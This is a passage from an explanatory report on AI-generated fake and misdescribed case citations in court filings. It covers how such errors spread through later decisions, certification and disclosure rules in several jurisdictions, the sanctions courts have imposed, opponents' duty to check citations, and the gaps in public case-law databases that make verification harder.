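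Measured figures cover only part of n. A Supreme Court opinion receives eight or nine citations from that court on average, and Clough and colleagues found that a quarter receive 11 or more. Lower courts add many more. There seem to be no comparable averages for ordinary trial orders or for the courts of appeals. UNC Law Library found that by June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata*, a trial ruling, 289 times according to Shepard's and 265 times according to KeyCite. But *Mata* is famous, so these counts are no guide to a typical order. Any total also overstates n, since many later decisions will cite the opinion for a different point.

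The growing-network model is a loose guide to c. A new case that cites an earlier one has about a 5% chance (0.43 divided by 8.6) of also picking up a particular authority from that opinion. The chance could be as high as 43% if the opinion cites only one authority on the point for which the judge needs support. Both figures include judges who went on to read the authority. The table uses 30% for c, and all its inputs are illustrative.

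| First decision | False authority | n | c | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial order | Fabricated | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Trial order | Misdescribed | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Published appellate opinion | Fabricated | 20 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Published appellate opinion | Misdescribed | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |

The values of d are higher for the appellate opinion because more people read it, and higher for a fabricated case because it is easier to expose. The appellate opinion's larger n still outweighs the better chance that the error is caught. A misdescribed case in an appellate opinion spreads 14 times as far as one in a trial order, and 50 times as far as a fabricated case in a trial order. Different guesses would change these ratios, but only an extreme difference in d would make errors spread further from trial orders than from appellate opinions.

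Courts can also copy an error from a decision that repeated it. If three trial judges copy the misdescribed case from the appellate opinion, their orders together lead to only 0.6 further repetitions, and the total levels off at just under four repetitions. If another court of appeals copies it in a published opinion, the process starts again with another three repetitions. Whether the error dies out therefore depends mostly on whether a second appellate court repeats it.

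R is an average of outcomes that can be far apart. If someone spots the error at its source, all the repetitions disappear together, so an R of 3 could mean an even chance of none and an even chance of six. The formula also treats c and d as fixed, but a judge has more reason to trust the point after the tenth repetition than after the first, so c probably rises and d falls. For an error that survives its first few years, like the one in *Santa Clara*, the formula will therefore give too low a value for R.

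### Have invented cases started to spread?

Christina Frohock, who teaches legal writing at the University of Miami, argues in *Ghosts at the Gate* (2025) that an invented case may gain "traction and respect through repetition and reliance". She compares this to Agloe, a town in New York State that did not exist when it first appeared on a map. As she explains in the University of Miami's *Law school professor calls for caution and care when using AI* (2025), the General Drafting Company invented the town in the 1930s to catch rivals who copied its maps. When Agloe appeared on a Rand McNally map, General Drafting threatened to sue. Rand McNally pointed to a real settlement at that spot, which had come into existence because people had seen the name on a respected map.

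An invented case cannot become real in that way, but the rule in it can become law. If an appeals court adopts a rule because of an invented case, the court's decision and holding are still genuine. Lower courts must follow the decision, and a lawyer who cites it is correctly citing real authority. Frohock's comparison therefore works better for rules than for cases.

Frohock told Cronkite News that invented cases might "appear in a court order and sway an actual dispute between actual parties". That has happened in *Shahid* and *Payne*, among other cases. There is very little evidence that later courts have then relied on such a decision. By June 2026, one later court had cited the fake *Varghese* opinion, and it did so to warn lawyers about it. The closest example is the CorMedix opinion, but a party to another lawsuit cited it, not a court.

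This is roughly what the estimate predicts even if many errors go unnoticed. A hundred trial orders with fabricated authorities would lead to about six repetitions, scattered among hundreds of thousands of cases. There has also been little time, only three and a half years since *Mata*. It took 13 years from *McKune* to Ellman and Ellman's article, and Waite's letter to Davis did not come out until 1963.

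For fabricated cases, the lack of examples is still mildly reassuring. Each new citation gives more lawyers and clerks a chance to search for the case and find nothing, so a fabrication that many courts had repeated would probably have come to light. The lack of examples is much less reassuring for misdescribed cases, because anyone who searches for the case will find it. The law librarian at UNC Law Library makes the general point that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and even then only if the court reported it.

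The way to find out would be to check opinions without waiting for a complaint. ProPublica's *Supreme Court Errors Are Not Hard to Find* did this for factual claims, checking a modest sample of Supreme Court opinions from 2011 to 2015 and finding seven errors, some of which came from submissions by parties and outside groups. Researchers could similarly open every authority cited in published appellate opinions from 2023 onwards, then trace who had cited the ones that turned out to be wrong.

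AI tools could also carry fabricated cases from one decision to the next. A research tool that searches court opinions might retrieve a ruling that punishes a lawyer and present one of the invented cases listed in it as real. Models trained on court opinions might also learn the names. Neither has been documented so far, and either would be hard to recognise, because a model asked the same question twice may well invent the same plausible name both times. If a chatbot cited "Brown v. Colvin", one of the fabricated cases that Cronkite News reported in an Arizona dispute over disability benefits, nobody could tell from the name alone whether it had copied the case or invented it again. *Varghese* would make a better test because it has an unusual name and a published text.

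## Certification rules, sanctions and the duty to check an opponent's citations

If a false authority never gets into a decision, later judges can't repeat it. The person who signs a filing has the first chance to keep it out, and the opposing side has the second. Since 2023, courts have tried to make signers more careful by requiring extra statements about AI or citations and by penalising lawyers who cite invented cases. Some judges now expect the opposing side to check the citations too.

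### What a signature already promises

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a brief or motion in a federal trial court, whether a lawyer or a self-represented litigant, certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing it. The signer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, after a reasonable inquiry. The rule does not mention AI, but a lawyer who has opened none of the cited cases has hardly made a reasonable inquiry.

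Enforcement is harder. An opponent who wants a penalty must first give the signer the motion and wait 21 days, and a signer who withdraws the filing in that time avoids the penalty. A judge can act without a motion, but some courts then require proof of bad faith. The Second Circuit does, which is one reason Castel's ruling in *Mata* discusses at length what the lawyers did after the warnings. Any penalty must also be no greater than what is needed to deter a repeat.

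Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour, which forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of law. A lawyer who believes an invented case is real does not know the statement is false, so the breach may begin only when they find out and say nothing. Courts also rely on the broader duty of competence. In *United States v. Farris*, the case about the brief prepared with CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit wrote in April 2026 that lawyers must verify their citations "no matter the tools attorneys use" (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*), and listed six steps for doing so.

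### Declaring the use of AI

Three weeks before the ruling in *Mata*, Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, decided that this was not enough. He ordered litigants to certify either that they would not draft filings with generative AI or that a human would check any AI-drafted text against printed reports or a traditional database. Other trial judges followed with a flurry of similar orders, according to The Texas Lawbook. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then became the first federal appeals court to consider such a rule. It would have required filers to certify that they had used no generative AI in drafting, or that any generated text "has been reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human".

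A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal "largely redundant of existing rules" and warned of satellite litigation, in which the parties fight about the certificate instead of the case. The Fifth Circuit dropped the idea in 2024 and reminded lawyers to check their filings. According to My Construction Expert's *Fifth Circuit Explains How (Not) to Use AI in Briefing*, the court held to that view in *Fletcher* in 2026, finding that its existing powers to discipline lawyers and punish abuse of the judicial process were sufficient.

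Other courts went ahead with rules. Starr's own district, the Northern District of Texas, has required since September 2024 that a brief prepared with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page", and the judge may then ask which parts were prepared that way. A May 2025 order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, is stricter. It requires filers to disclose that they used AI, mark the portions it generated, name the tool, describe how they used it, and certify that they verified every citation. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, gives both as examples in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026).

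Disclosure gives a busy judge a hint about where to look, but it covers whether AI was used, not whether the citations are accurate. The signer may not even know that AI was used, like the K&L Gates lawyers who received an AI-written outline from another firm. The Council also noted that lawyers' software increasingly has AI built in, so it "might be difficult to distinguish when AI has been used". Lawyers also have a reason not to disclose, since a careful lawyer who does so invites suspicion that a careless one who forgets the notice avoids.

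New York's courts and legislators disagree about whether to require disclosure of AI use. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* describes a bill that would require an affidavit with any court paper drafted using generative AI. The New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026) explains that the courts' own rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026 and does not require disclosure. Anyone who uses AI must instead make sure that the paper contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Individual courts may adopt a model rule, quoted in Pospis Law's *New York Courts' New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, under which a signature certifies that the signer has made this check.

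### Vouching for each authority

Ontario requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify their authorities whether or not they used AI. Since 1 December 2024, every factum, the Canadian term for a written argument, has needed a statement that the signer is "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority" it cites. The lawyer, the self-represented litigant, or someone they authorise must sign it. The Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg 384/24)* (2024) explains that, unless there is evidence to the contrary, the rule presumes an authority is authentic if it appears on a government or court website, with a commercial publisher of court decisions, or on CanLII, a free Canadian database. Signers can therefore check each case by finding it in one of those places.

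Several of Florida's judicial circuits had adopted their own orders on AI, with differing requirements. On 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (SC2026-0673) replaced them with one sentence. From 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A separate order the same day barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification rules.

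A month later, the Supreme Court of Texas proposed a more detailed rule. Under its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), the signer would promise to have read the whole filing and checked its accuracy, in particular that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". It too covers lawyers and self-represented parties. The court took comments until 1 September and expected the rule to take effect on 1 October. In April, a Connecticut committee proposed a rule under which citation errors from misused AI could end a case, according to *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* (Sawicki, 2026).

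| Rule | What the signer states | When it applies | Does it reach a misdescribed authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | After reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing | Every brief and motion | Yes, if the argument depends on it |
| Fifth Circuit proposal (dropped) | No generative AI, or a human reviewed its text | Every brief | Only in AI-generated text |
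| Northern District of Texas | The party used generative AI | AI-assisted briefs | No |
| Ontario | Every authority is authentic | Every factum | No |
| New York model rule | The signer checked for fabricated material | AI-assisted papers | Probably only false quotations |
| Florida | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Every filing | Unclear |
| Texas proposal | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Every filing | Yes |

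The differences in wording matter because misdescribed authorities are harder to find than invented ones. A lawyer could truthfully sign Ontario's certificate for the brief in *Fletcher*, despite its 15 false quotations, if all the cases it cited existed. Florida's court did not explain whether "accurately cited" refers only to the name, volume and page or also to the point the case supports. The Texas wording is clearer. A comment attached to it excludes disputes about how to interpret a real case, so an opponent can't turn every disagreement over a holding into an accusation.

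Florida's rule and the Texas proposal also change the standard of fault, at least as written. Florida's signer promises only "to the best of" their knowledge that there are good grounds for the document, and Texas qualifies its promise about groundless claims in the same way, but neither qualifies the promise about citations. A lawyer who honestly trusted a chatbot's fabricated citation would therefore still have made a false statement. Judges keep their discretion over how to respond, though Texas would require them to presume good faith and to consider lighter penalties before dismissing a case.

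### England leaves it to the professions

The High Court in England considered the question in two cases that it heard together. In the first, Frederick Ayinde was suing the London borough of Haringey. In *The insider*, Regan (2025) counted five fake authorities in his lawyers' papers. No explanation of where they came from has been accepted. In April 2025, a judge ordered Ayinde's barrister and the law centre representing him to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs, an order that makes lawyers pay personally for expense they have caused. In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun did legal research with AI tools and gave it to his solicitor, who filed it without checking. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

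The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) followed on 6 June. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, wrote that courts must be able to "rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before it". According to the judgment, a court that can't rely on a lawyer's integrity can admonish them publicly, order them to pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or call the police. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025) notes that the hearing was about contempt. The judges thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, and referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

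The penalties did not depend on proof that anyone had used AI. Citing a non-existent case was already misconduct for a lawyer, and this became the main argument against new rules. In January 2025, the Civil Justice Council set up a working group to decide whether lawyers should declare AI use in court documents. The group provisionally proposed that a document needs no declaration if it names the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) reports a "strong consensus" for this among consultation responses, though Weightmans is a law firm that took part in the consultation.

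The final report, published on 30 October 2026, kept to that position. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the group made 15 recommendations and rejected both a general declaration and a duty to name the AI tools used. It recommended a new practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules, to clarify lawyers' responsibility for checking and the penalties for misuse. It also recommended that witnesses declare that AI has not shaped the substance of their statements, and that experts declare if AI has shaped their reports.

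This approach works best for people bound by professional duties. Litigants without lawyers fell outside the group's terms of reference, but the group asked the Council to consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The interim report had acknowledged that judges can rely on lawyers' professional duties, and that litigants without lawyers have no such duties. It also expressed reluctance to discourage these litigants from using AI, since they may have no other source of advice.

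### Does signing a certificate make anyone check?

A certificate could remind lawyers to check their citations, since a lawyer about to certify that the authorities are authentic may realise that nobody has opened the cases. Ontario's rule comes close to specifying where to check. A certificate could also make fault easier to prove. Under Rule 11, a judge has to ask whether the inquiry was reasonable, while under Florida's wording it is enough to show that a cited case does not exist.

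Critics argue that a careless lawyer will sign the certificate as carelessly as the brief. Peter LoDuca's signature in *Mata* already certified a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11, though he had read none of the cases. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks of AI and then file invented cases anyway. Pfefferkorn still recommends that every court require such a declaration, because many lawyers in the cases had not understood that the tools make mistakes. Critics are also right that some of the rules repeat existing duties. Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* acknowledges that the rule "does not create new obligations".

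Repeating the old duty may do some good if it is too vague for people to act on. Self-represented litigants would not learn from "reasonable inquiry" that they should look up each case, but "exist and are accurately cited" comes close to an instruction to do so. I expect the wording alone to have little effect on experienced lawyers, who know that they should read what they cite.

 

No court or researcher seems to have compared filings from before and after one of these rules took effect. Pfefferkorn notes that the problem persisted despite standing orders, but it might have grown faster without them. Counting court decisions will not show whether the rules work either, because a court that adopts one may also check filings more closely and so catch more cases.

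Florida offers a better test because some of its circuits had local certification orders before June 2026, others had none, and all now have the same rule. Researchers could check random samples of briefs from both groups, before and after the change. If 5% of briefs contained a false authority and the rule halved that, about 900 briefs in each sample would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the starting rate were 1%, each sample would need about 4,700.

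### What courts have imposed

In April 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000. Ochsner reports that later penalties were many times higher, partly because lawyers could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* covers *Noland*, and UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* and *Oozing Into the Courts* describe the rulings from the summer of 2026.

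| Date | Case or court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | $5,000 fine |
| September 2025 | *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California | $10,000 fine, referral to the State Bar, copy of the ruling to the client |
| 2025 | Illinois | $59,500 to the opposing law firm |
| December 2025 | Federal district court, Oregon | $15,500 fine |
| June 2026 | *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, Seventh Circuit | $5,000 fine |
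| July 2026 | *In re Rosslyn2016*, Texas bankruptcy court | $29,877 in the other side's fees, six hours of training |
| July 2026 | *In re Romero*, Seventh Circuit | Reminder to take care |
| July 2026 | *Daghra v. Hinkley*, Michigan | Warning to a government lawyer |

Although the largest penalties have grown, the smallest have not. In *Perez-Castillo*, roughly half the cases in a brief did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. The lawyer paid $5,000, the same amount Mata's lawyers had paid three years earlier. Six weeks later, other judges of the same court gave a creditor's lawyer only a reminder. Judge Hamilton dissented, citing "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations", and wanted a sanction like those in the court's other recent cases.

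The consequences of a fine can also be worse than the fine itself. Calvert describes a Massachusetts judge who refused in May 2026 to let T. Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer, appear in a case there. A federal judge in Wyoming had sanctioned Morgan the year before over eight non-existent cases, and the Massachusetts judge saw no sign that he had learned from it. Courts can penalize clients too, as the bankruptcy judge in *Rosslyn2016* did by making them liable for the $29,877 along with their lawyer.

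Courts are consistently harsher with lawyers who hide their mistakes. The judges in *Fletcher* would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been open from the start, and the Oregon judge criticised a lawyer for not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic". Leniency for candour encourages lawyers to admit mistakes early, before a judge relies on the citation. It also lowers the penalty for skipping the check and apologising if someone notices.

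### Do the penalties deter?

The number of cases kept growing as penalties rose, but lawyers were also using AI more, so the growth alone does not show that penalties fail to deter them. Self-represented litigants provide a rough comparison because they face no professional discipline. If professional penalties were deterring lawyers, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of the American cases.

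Sanctions barely deter lawyers. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn found 114 American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database and 160 involving self-represented litigants, so lawyers accounted for 42%. Their share was about 40% of 1,058 cases in June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, and 40% in October 2026, according to Vaquill AI. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the number of cases involving lawyers grew about fivefold, and the number involving self-represented litigants grew about five and a half times. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster, and judges may watch them more closely, either of which would hide some deterrence. Still, a strong effect ought to be visible.

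Part of the explanation is that sanctions deter only lawyers who know the risk and weigh it. Suppose a lawyer can check a brief's ten citations in two hours, worth $600. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the brief has about an even chance of containing a false citation. On cost alone, checking is worthwhile if at least 24% of briefs with false citations lead to a $5,000 fine, or at least 4% lead to a $30,000 fee award. Damage to a lawyer's reputation lowers both thresholds, but nobody knows how many false citations courts catch, and lawyers who trust the chatbot do not make this calculation.

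Nine in ten firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. That partly reflects how many American lawyers work in such firms, but small firms also have fewer people to check a draft and less money for databases. But Calvert notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, a large and well-known New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with invented citations. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case. One of them appeared in four cases within 30 days, so he had probably filed some of the papers before the first ruling.

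The usual penalties are poorly suited to self-represented litigants, who are involved in 60% of American cases. Courts can strike a filing, dismiss the claim or order costs, but a financial penalty has little effect on someone who can't pay it, and dismissal may end a valid claim because of a bad citation. Self-represented litigants also often don't subscribe to the databases lawyers use. Requiring them to certify that a case exists is fair only if they have a practical way to check.

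### The opponent's duty to look

UIC Law Library explains that American lawyers must report another lawyer's serious misconduct if they know of it, but have no general duty to investigate an opponent's filings. Judges have nevertheless begun to expect lawyers to investigate those filings.

In *Noland*, the court fined the losing side's lawyer $10,000 over invented quotations and citations. It awarded the winner no fees, partly because the winner's lawyer had not alerted the judges to the fakes and seemed not to know about them until the judges raised the matter. Two months earlier, in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a federal judge in Texas wrote that the court expects all parties to report such errors and encouraged "greater diligence in flagging citation errors".

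In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the plaintiff sued the city and a landowner after tripping on a loose brick, and lost. Her lawyer's appeal brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented about ten others. Neither defendant's lawyer told the court. The city's lawyer explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief about the city. Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the defence that "it was your responsibility also to alert the court". The defendants still won the appeal in June 2026.

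The argument for expecting opponents to check citations is that they have to answer the brief anyway, know the subject and usually have a database. But a lawyer whose client is winning has little reason to spend hours on a weak brief, and the client has to pay for them. When the other side is self-represented, the client may never recover the money. A party without a lawyer may be unable to check the citations it receives, so an expectation that applies only to represented parties would leave out the cases that most need checking.

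Fee awards give lawyers some incentive to check an opponent's citations by paying them for the work. The $59,500 in Illinois went to the firm that discovered the fake citations. In *Rosslyn2016*, the trustee's lawyers billed for 44.6 hours, at about $670 an hour. Under *Noland*, a side that misses the fakes can't expect to be paid for them. Fee awards also tend to be larger than fines because they are based on the opponent's bill, which gives the opponent a reason to bill more hours. A judge can prevent that by awarding fees only for the hours needed to find and report the errors.

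None of this works if both sides make the same mistake. Amir (2026) reported in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* that a judge in Mississippi removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it. Fee awards would cancel out, and neither side could claim to have helped the court. A fine payable to the court would still punish both. Removing the lawyers does too, but then both clients, who may have known nothing about the citations, have to find and pay for new ones.

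## Public records that show whether a case exists

People can meet a duty to check citations only if they can look them up. This requires an identifier that leads to only one decision, a register of every decision, and an unaltered copy of the text. Canada comes fairly close to providing all of this for free. In the United States, judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service contains them all, and the most common identifiers come from commercial publishers.

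### Four kinds of identifier

| Identifier | Example | Who assigns it | When | Where to look it up for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter citation | 678 F.Supp.3d 443 | Publisher | When the volume goes to press | CourtListener, for most decisions |
| Database number | 2019 WL 1396975 | Westlaw or Lexis | When the company adds the document | No complete free index |
| Neutral citation | 2025 HRTO 2715 | The court | With the decision | The court's own site, or a national one |
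| European Case Law Identifier | ECLI:EU:C:2014:317 | The court or a national authority | Usually with the decision | The EU's search engine, for countries that take part |

*Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) points out that a new decision on a court's website has no reporter volume or page to cite until a publisher prints it. Short decisions can also share a page, and therefore a citation. Some old abbreviations are ambiguous. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and two of those series have a case on that page.

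The neutral citation in the table belongs to a 2025 decision of the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, and lawyers cite its numbered paragraphs instead of pages. About 20 American states issue neutral citations, according to Palin. But Citeblog, a blog about legal citation, counts 27 state high courts that still treat Thomson Reuters's printed volumes as the official version and require lawyers to cite their page numbers.

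The European identifier, ECLI, always has five parts, according to the European e-Justice Portal: the letters ECLI, the jurisdiction (such as EU), the court (such as C for the Court of Justice), the year and a serial number. The format does not guarantee that anyone can open the decision. The Council of the European Union thought a common search engine would be useful but did not make it a condition of using the identifiers. When the engine opened in May 2016, it covered about 4 million decisions and only seven member states had joined, according to EUbusiness' *European Case Law Identifier*.

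### Why an invented Westlaw number is hard to disprove

The number in *Bevins*, 2019 WL 1396975, was plausible for a Pennsylvania decision of March 2019 but belonged to a New York decision. Westlaw had apparently assigned more than a million numbers by that March, so an invented seven-digit number will often match a real document. Only someone with access to Westlaw can find out which. Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per search, so checking ten such citations could cost up to $1,000.

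Without access, a reader has to search using the other details in the citation, which normally include the court, the date and the docket number the court gave the lawsuit. For a federal case, anyone can enter the docket number in PACER, the federal courts' online records system, which charges 10 cents a page but waives bills of up to $30 a quarter. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Temporary PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026) announces a rise to 12 cents, with a waiver of up to $40. If the docket number belongs to different parties, the citation is probably false. If the citation has no docket number, the reader can only search by name.

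Even a Westlaw or Lexis subscriber can't treat a failed search by name as proof that a case doesn't exist. McAlister's *Missing Decisions* found that many federal appellate decisions are missing from Westlaw and Lexis, at least a quarter in most circuits. A search by Westlaw number is more conclusive, because Westlaw assigns those numbers. If Westlaw has no document at that number, the citation is almost certainly wrong.

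### The free collections and their gaps

CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, contains over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts. Free Law Project estimates that it includes more than 99.9% of the country's precedential decisions. About 200 programs check court websites and download new decisions. Many older decisions come from the Caselaw Access Project, for which Harvard's law library digitised its printed reports, which go back more than 365 years.

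Harvard's data stops in 2018. LLRX (2023), an online journal for law librarians, concluded that the two collections together had every published decision up to that year and every decision of the federal and state appellate courts. The claim about appellate courts seems to conflict with McAlister's count and is probably true only of published opinions. The journal also found that CourtListener had some newer appellate decisions without their reporter citations, and that its coverage of recent federal trial court opinions was incomplete. Price (2017) reported in *Free Law Project Announces Every Free PACER Opinion Now Available on CourtListener.com* that Free Law Project had copied every opinion PACER offered for free, about 3.4 million documents.

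To add the missing citations, Free Law Project is now scanning the printed volumes published since Harvard stopped. By April 2026, it had scanned 200,000 pages and was aiming for 2.5 million by the autumn.

CourtListener's lookup tool, described in Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, covers 18.1 million citations. A user submits up to 64,000 characters of text, about 50 pages, and the tool extracts the citations and looks up as many as 60 a minute. It rejects "33 Umbrella 422" because no such reporter exists, and it returns "not found" for "1 U.S. 200" because the reporter is real but no case matches. The tool ignores statutes and law journals. It returns whatever case is printed at the cited page, so the user still has to check that the names match.

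The tool is meant for programmers, but people have also been able to use it through a chatbot since May 2026, according to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Is Now Available Inside Claude* (2026). Searching by name can mislead, since a search for the invented case *Varghese* finds Castel's order. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw puts a warning on rulings that discuss invented cases.

CanLII covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete from 2001 onwards. The Ontario tribunal in the table's example wrote that a person could check an AI's cases with "a simple search on CanLII". It is therefore fair for Ontario to require a certificate of authenticity from someone without a lawyer, while complying with a similar American rule may require a subscription.

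CanLII is much less open to computer programs. According to a 2026 blog post by Liu and colleagues, CanLII did not allow automated agents (AI programs that search on their own). In 2024 it sued an AI company, Caseway, for the alleged "systematic download and scraping" of its records, according to Law360's *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping*. LexisNexis's Canadian terms also forbid outside agents without written permission. A2AJ, a newer Canadian tool that lets AI search for cases, still has gaps in its coverage, according to National Magazine. A person in Canada can check one case in a minute, but a court that wanted to screen every filing automatically would need CanLII's agreement.

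The National Archives runs Find Case Law for England and Wales. Courts have sent it their judgments directly since April 2022, and it has older ones from 2001 onwards. The National Archives' *Courts and coverage* warns that the record is incomplete. Find Case Law does not routinely receive judgments from the Crown Courts, county courts or magistrates' courts, and it may lack rulings given aloud. Research by the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, as described by Local Government Lawyer, found that around one in five judgments that should have appeared in its first full year did not. People can search it freely, but the National Archives' *When you need permission* says that bulk searches by computer need a separate licence.

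### How missing records make real citations look invented

In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) measured the effect of gaps like these in Ukraine. Ukrainian courts mostly cite legislation, so the experiment tested citations of statutory articles instead of cases. Ovcharov put 100 legal questions to four commercial models and looked up each article they cited in a graph built from court decisions. An article counted as real if at least one decision in the graph cited it.

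Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers against two versions of the citation graph. The sparse version had about 467,000 citations from roughly 33,000 decisions, while the dense one, made ten weeks later, had 331 million citations from 58 million decisions. Depending on the model, 15% to 21% of citations seemed invented when checked against the sparse graph, but only 0.1% to 1.1% when checked against the dense one.

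The sparse graph mostly measured how often courts cite an article. If a collector has gathered a share p of all citations at random, and courts have cited an article k times, the chance that the article appears in the collection is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The sparse graph had roughly 0.15% of the citations. At that rate, an article that courts have cited 1,000 times has a 78% chance of appearing, and one cited 100 times has a 14% chance. Ovcharov tested this explanation by drawing random samples from the dense graph. A sample as small as the sparse graph gave nearly the same scores, with an average error of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

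Ovcharov then checked the flagged articles against a separate register of legislation. The sparse graph had flagged 54 articles in a fifth system's answers, all of them real. They included all six articles in the Customs Code's chapter on customs offences, which the system had correctly cited when asked about them. The dense graph flagged only four articles from the main experiment. Two were certainly invented, including Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193. One was real, but no court in the graph had cited it. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which parliament may have repealed.

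An earlier version of the paper presented the sparse graph's results as the models' error rates and took the 54 false alarms as a sign that the test was cautious. Ovcharov expects even more false alarms with case law because registers of cases have more gaps, but did not test this.

The Princeton benchmark included 132 genuine citations to American cases that CourtListener's lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could also search the web, flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, confirmed 40 citations through other searches and left 33 undecided. The test probably contained about a thousand genuine citations, so CourtListener could not match roughly one in eight. This is consistent with the 99.9% figure for precedential decisions, because lawyers also cite unpublished rulings and the collection lacks the citations for some decisions it holds.

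A failed lookup is stronger evidence of a false citation when the register has fewer gaps and when more citations are false. The next table shows the share of "not found" results that would be false citations at the error rates Liu and colleagues measured for the best GPT-4o version (1.23%) and GPT-5.1 (6.57%). The shares are based on the assumption that no false citation matches a real case, which makes the lookup seem more reliable than it is.

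| Genuine citations missing from the register | 1.23% of citations false | 6.57% of citations false |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 9% | 36% |
| 5% | 20% | 58% |
| 1% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 99% |

At CourtListener's apparent coverage, most failed lookups would involve real cases, even in briefs written by the worse model. A judge should therefore respond to a failed lookup by searching elsewhere or asking for a copy, not by imposing a penalty. At 99.9% coverage, a failed lookup would be strong evidence that the case doesn't exist.

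### What better records would cost

Courts could require parties to file a copy of each unpublished case they cite. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1(b), in force since December 2006, requires a copy of a federal decision only if it is not in "a publicly accessible electronic database", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The Advisory Committee explains in its note that a commercial database counts as publicly accessible, so a lawyer who cites a Westlaw number normally doesn't have to attach anything. The rule also covers only appeals.

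Shay Elbaum proposes requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to attach every unpublished case they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). The rule would help most in trial courts, where most lawsuits begin. Someone who trusted a chatbot would discover that a case was missing when they tried to attach it, before filing. The other side would also get the text without paying for it, which matters most to a party without a legal database subscription.

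Attaching unpublished rulings makes more work for the filer and lengthens the filing. Ten rulings of 15 pages each would add 150 pages. Litigants who can't afford Westlaw would have to leave out a useful ruling that is available only there, though they probably shouldn't cite one they haven't read. A dishonest or very trusting filer can also attach a fake, as Mata's lawyers did with *Varghese*.

A cheaper step would be for Westlaw and Lexis to let anyone check the database numbers they assign for free. A public page could give the case name, court, date and docket number for any number a user enters, without the text of the opinion. For the citation in *Bevins*, it would have shown a New York federal case instead of a Pennsylvania one. The companies already have this information and would probably lose little by sharing it, since customers pay mainly for the opinions and research tools. They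 might still resist because competitors could copy the index, although a limit on requests, like CourtListener's, would slow copying. Courts could accept database numbers only from publishers that provide such a page.

A confirmation page would not show what the case holds. It would have confirmed that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* exists, but the lawyer in *Fletcher* cited that case for the opposite of its outcome.

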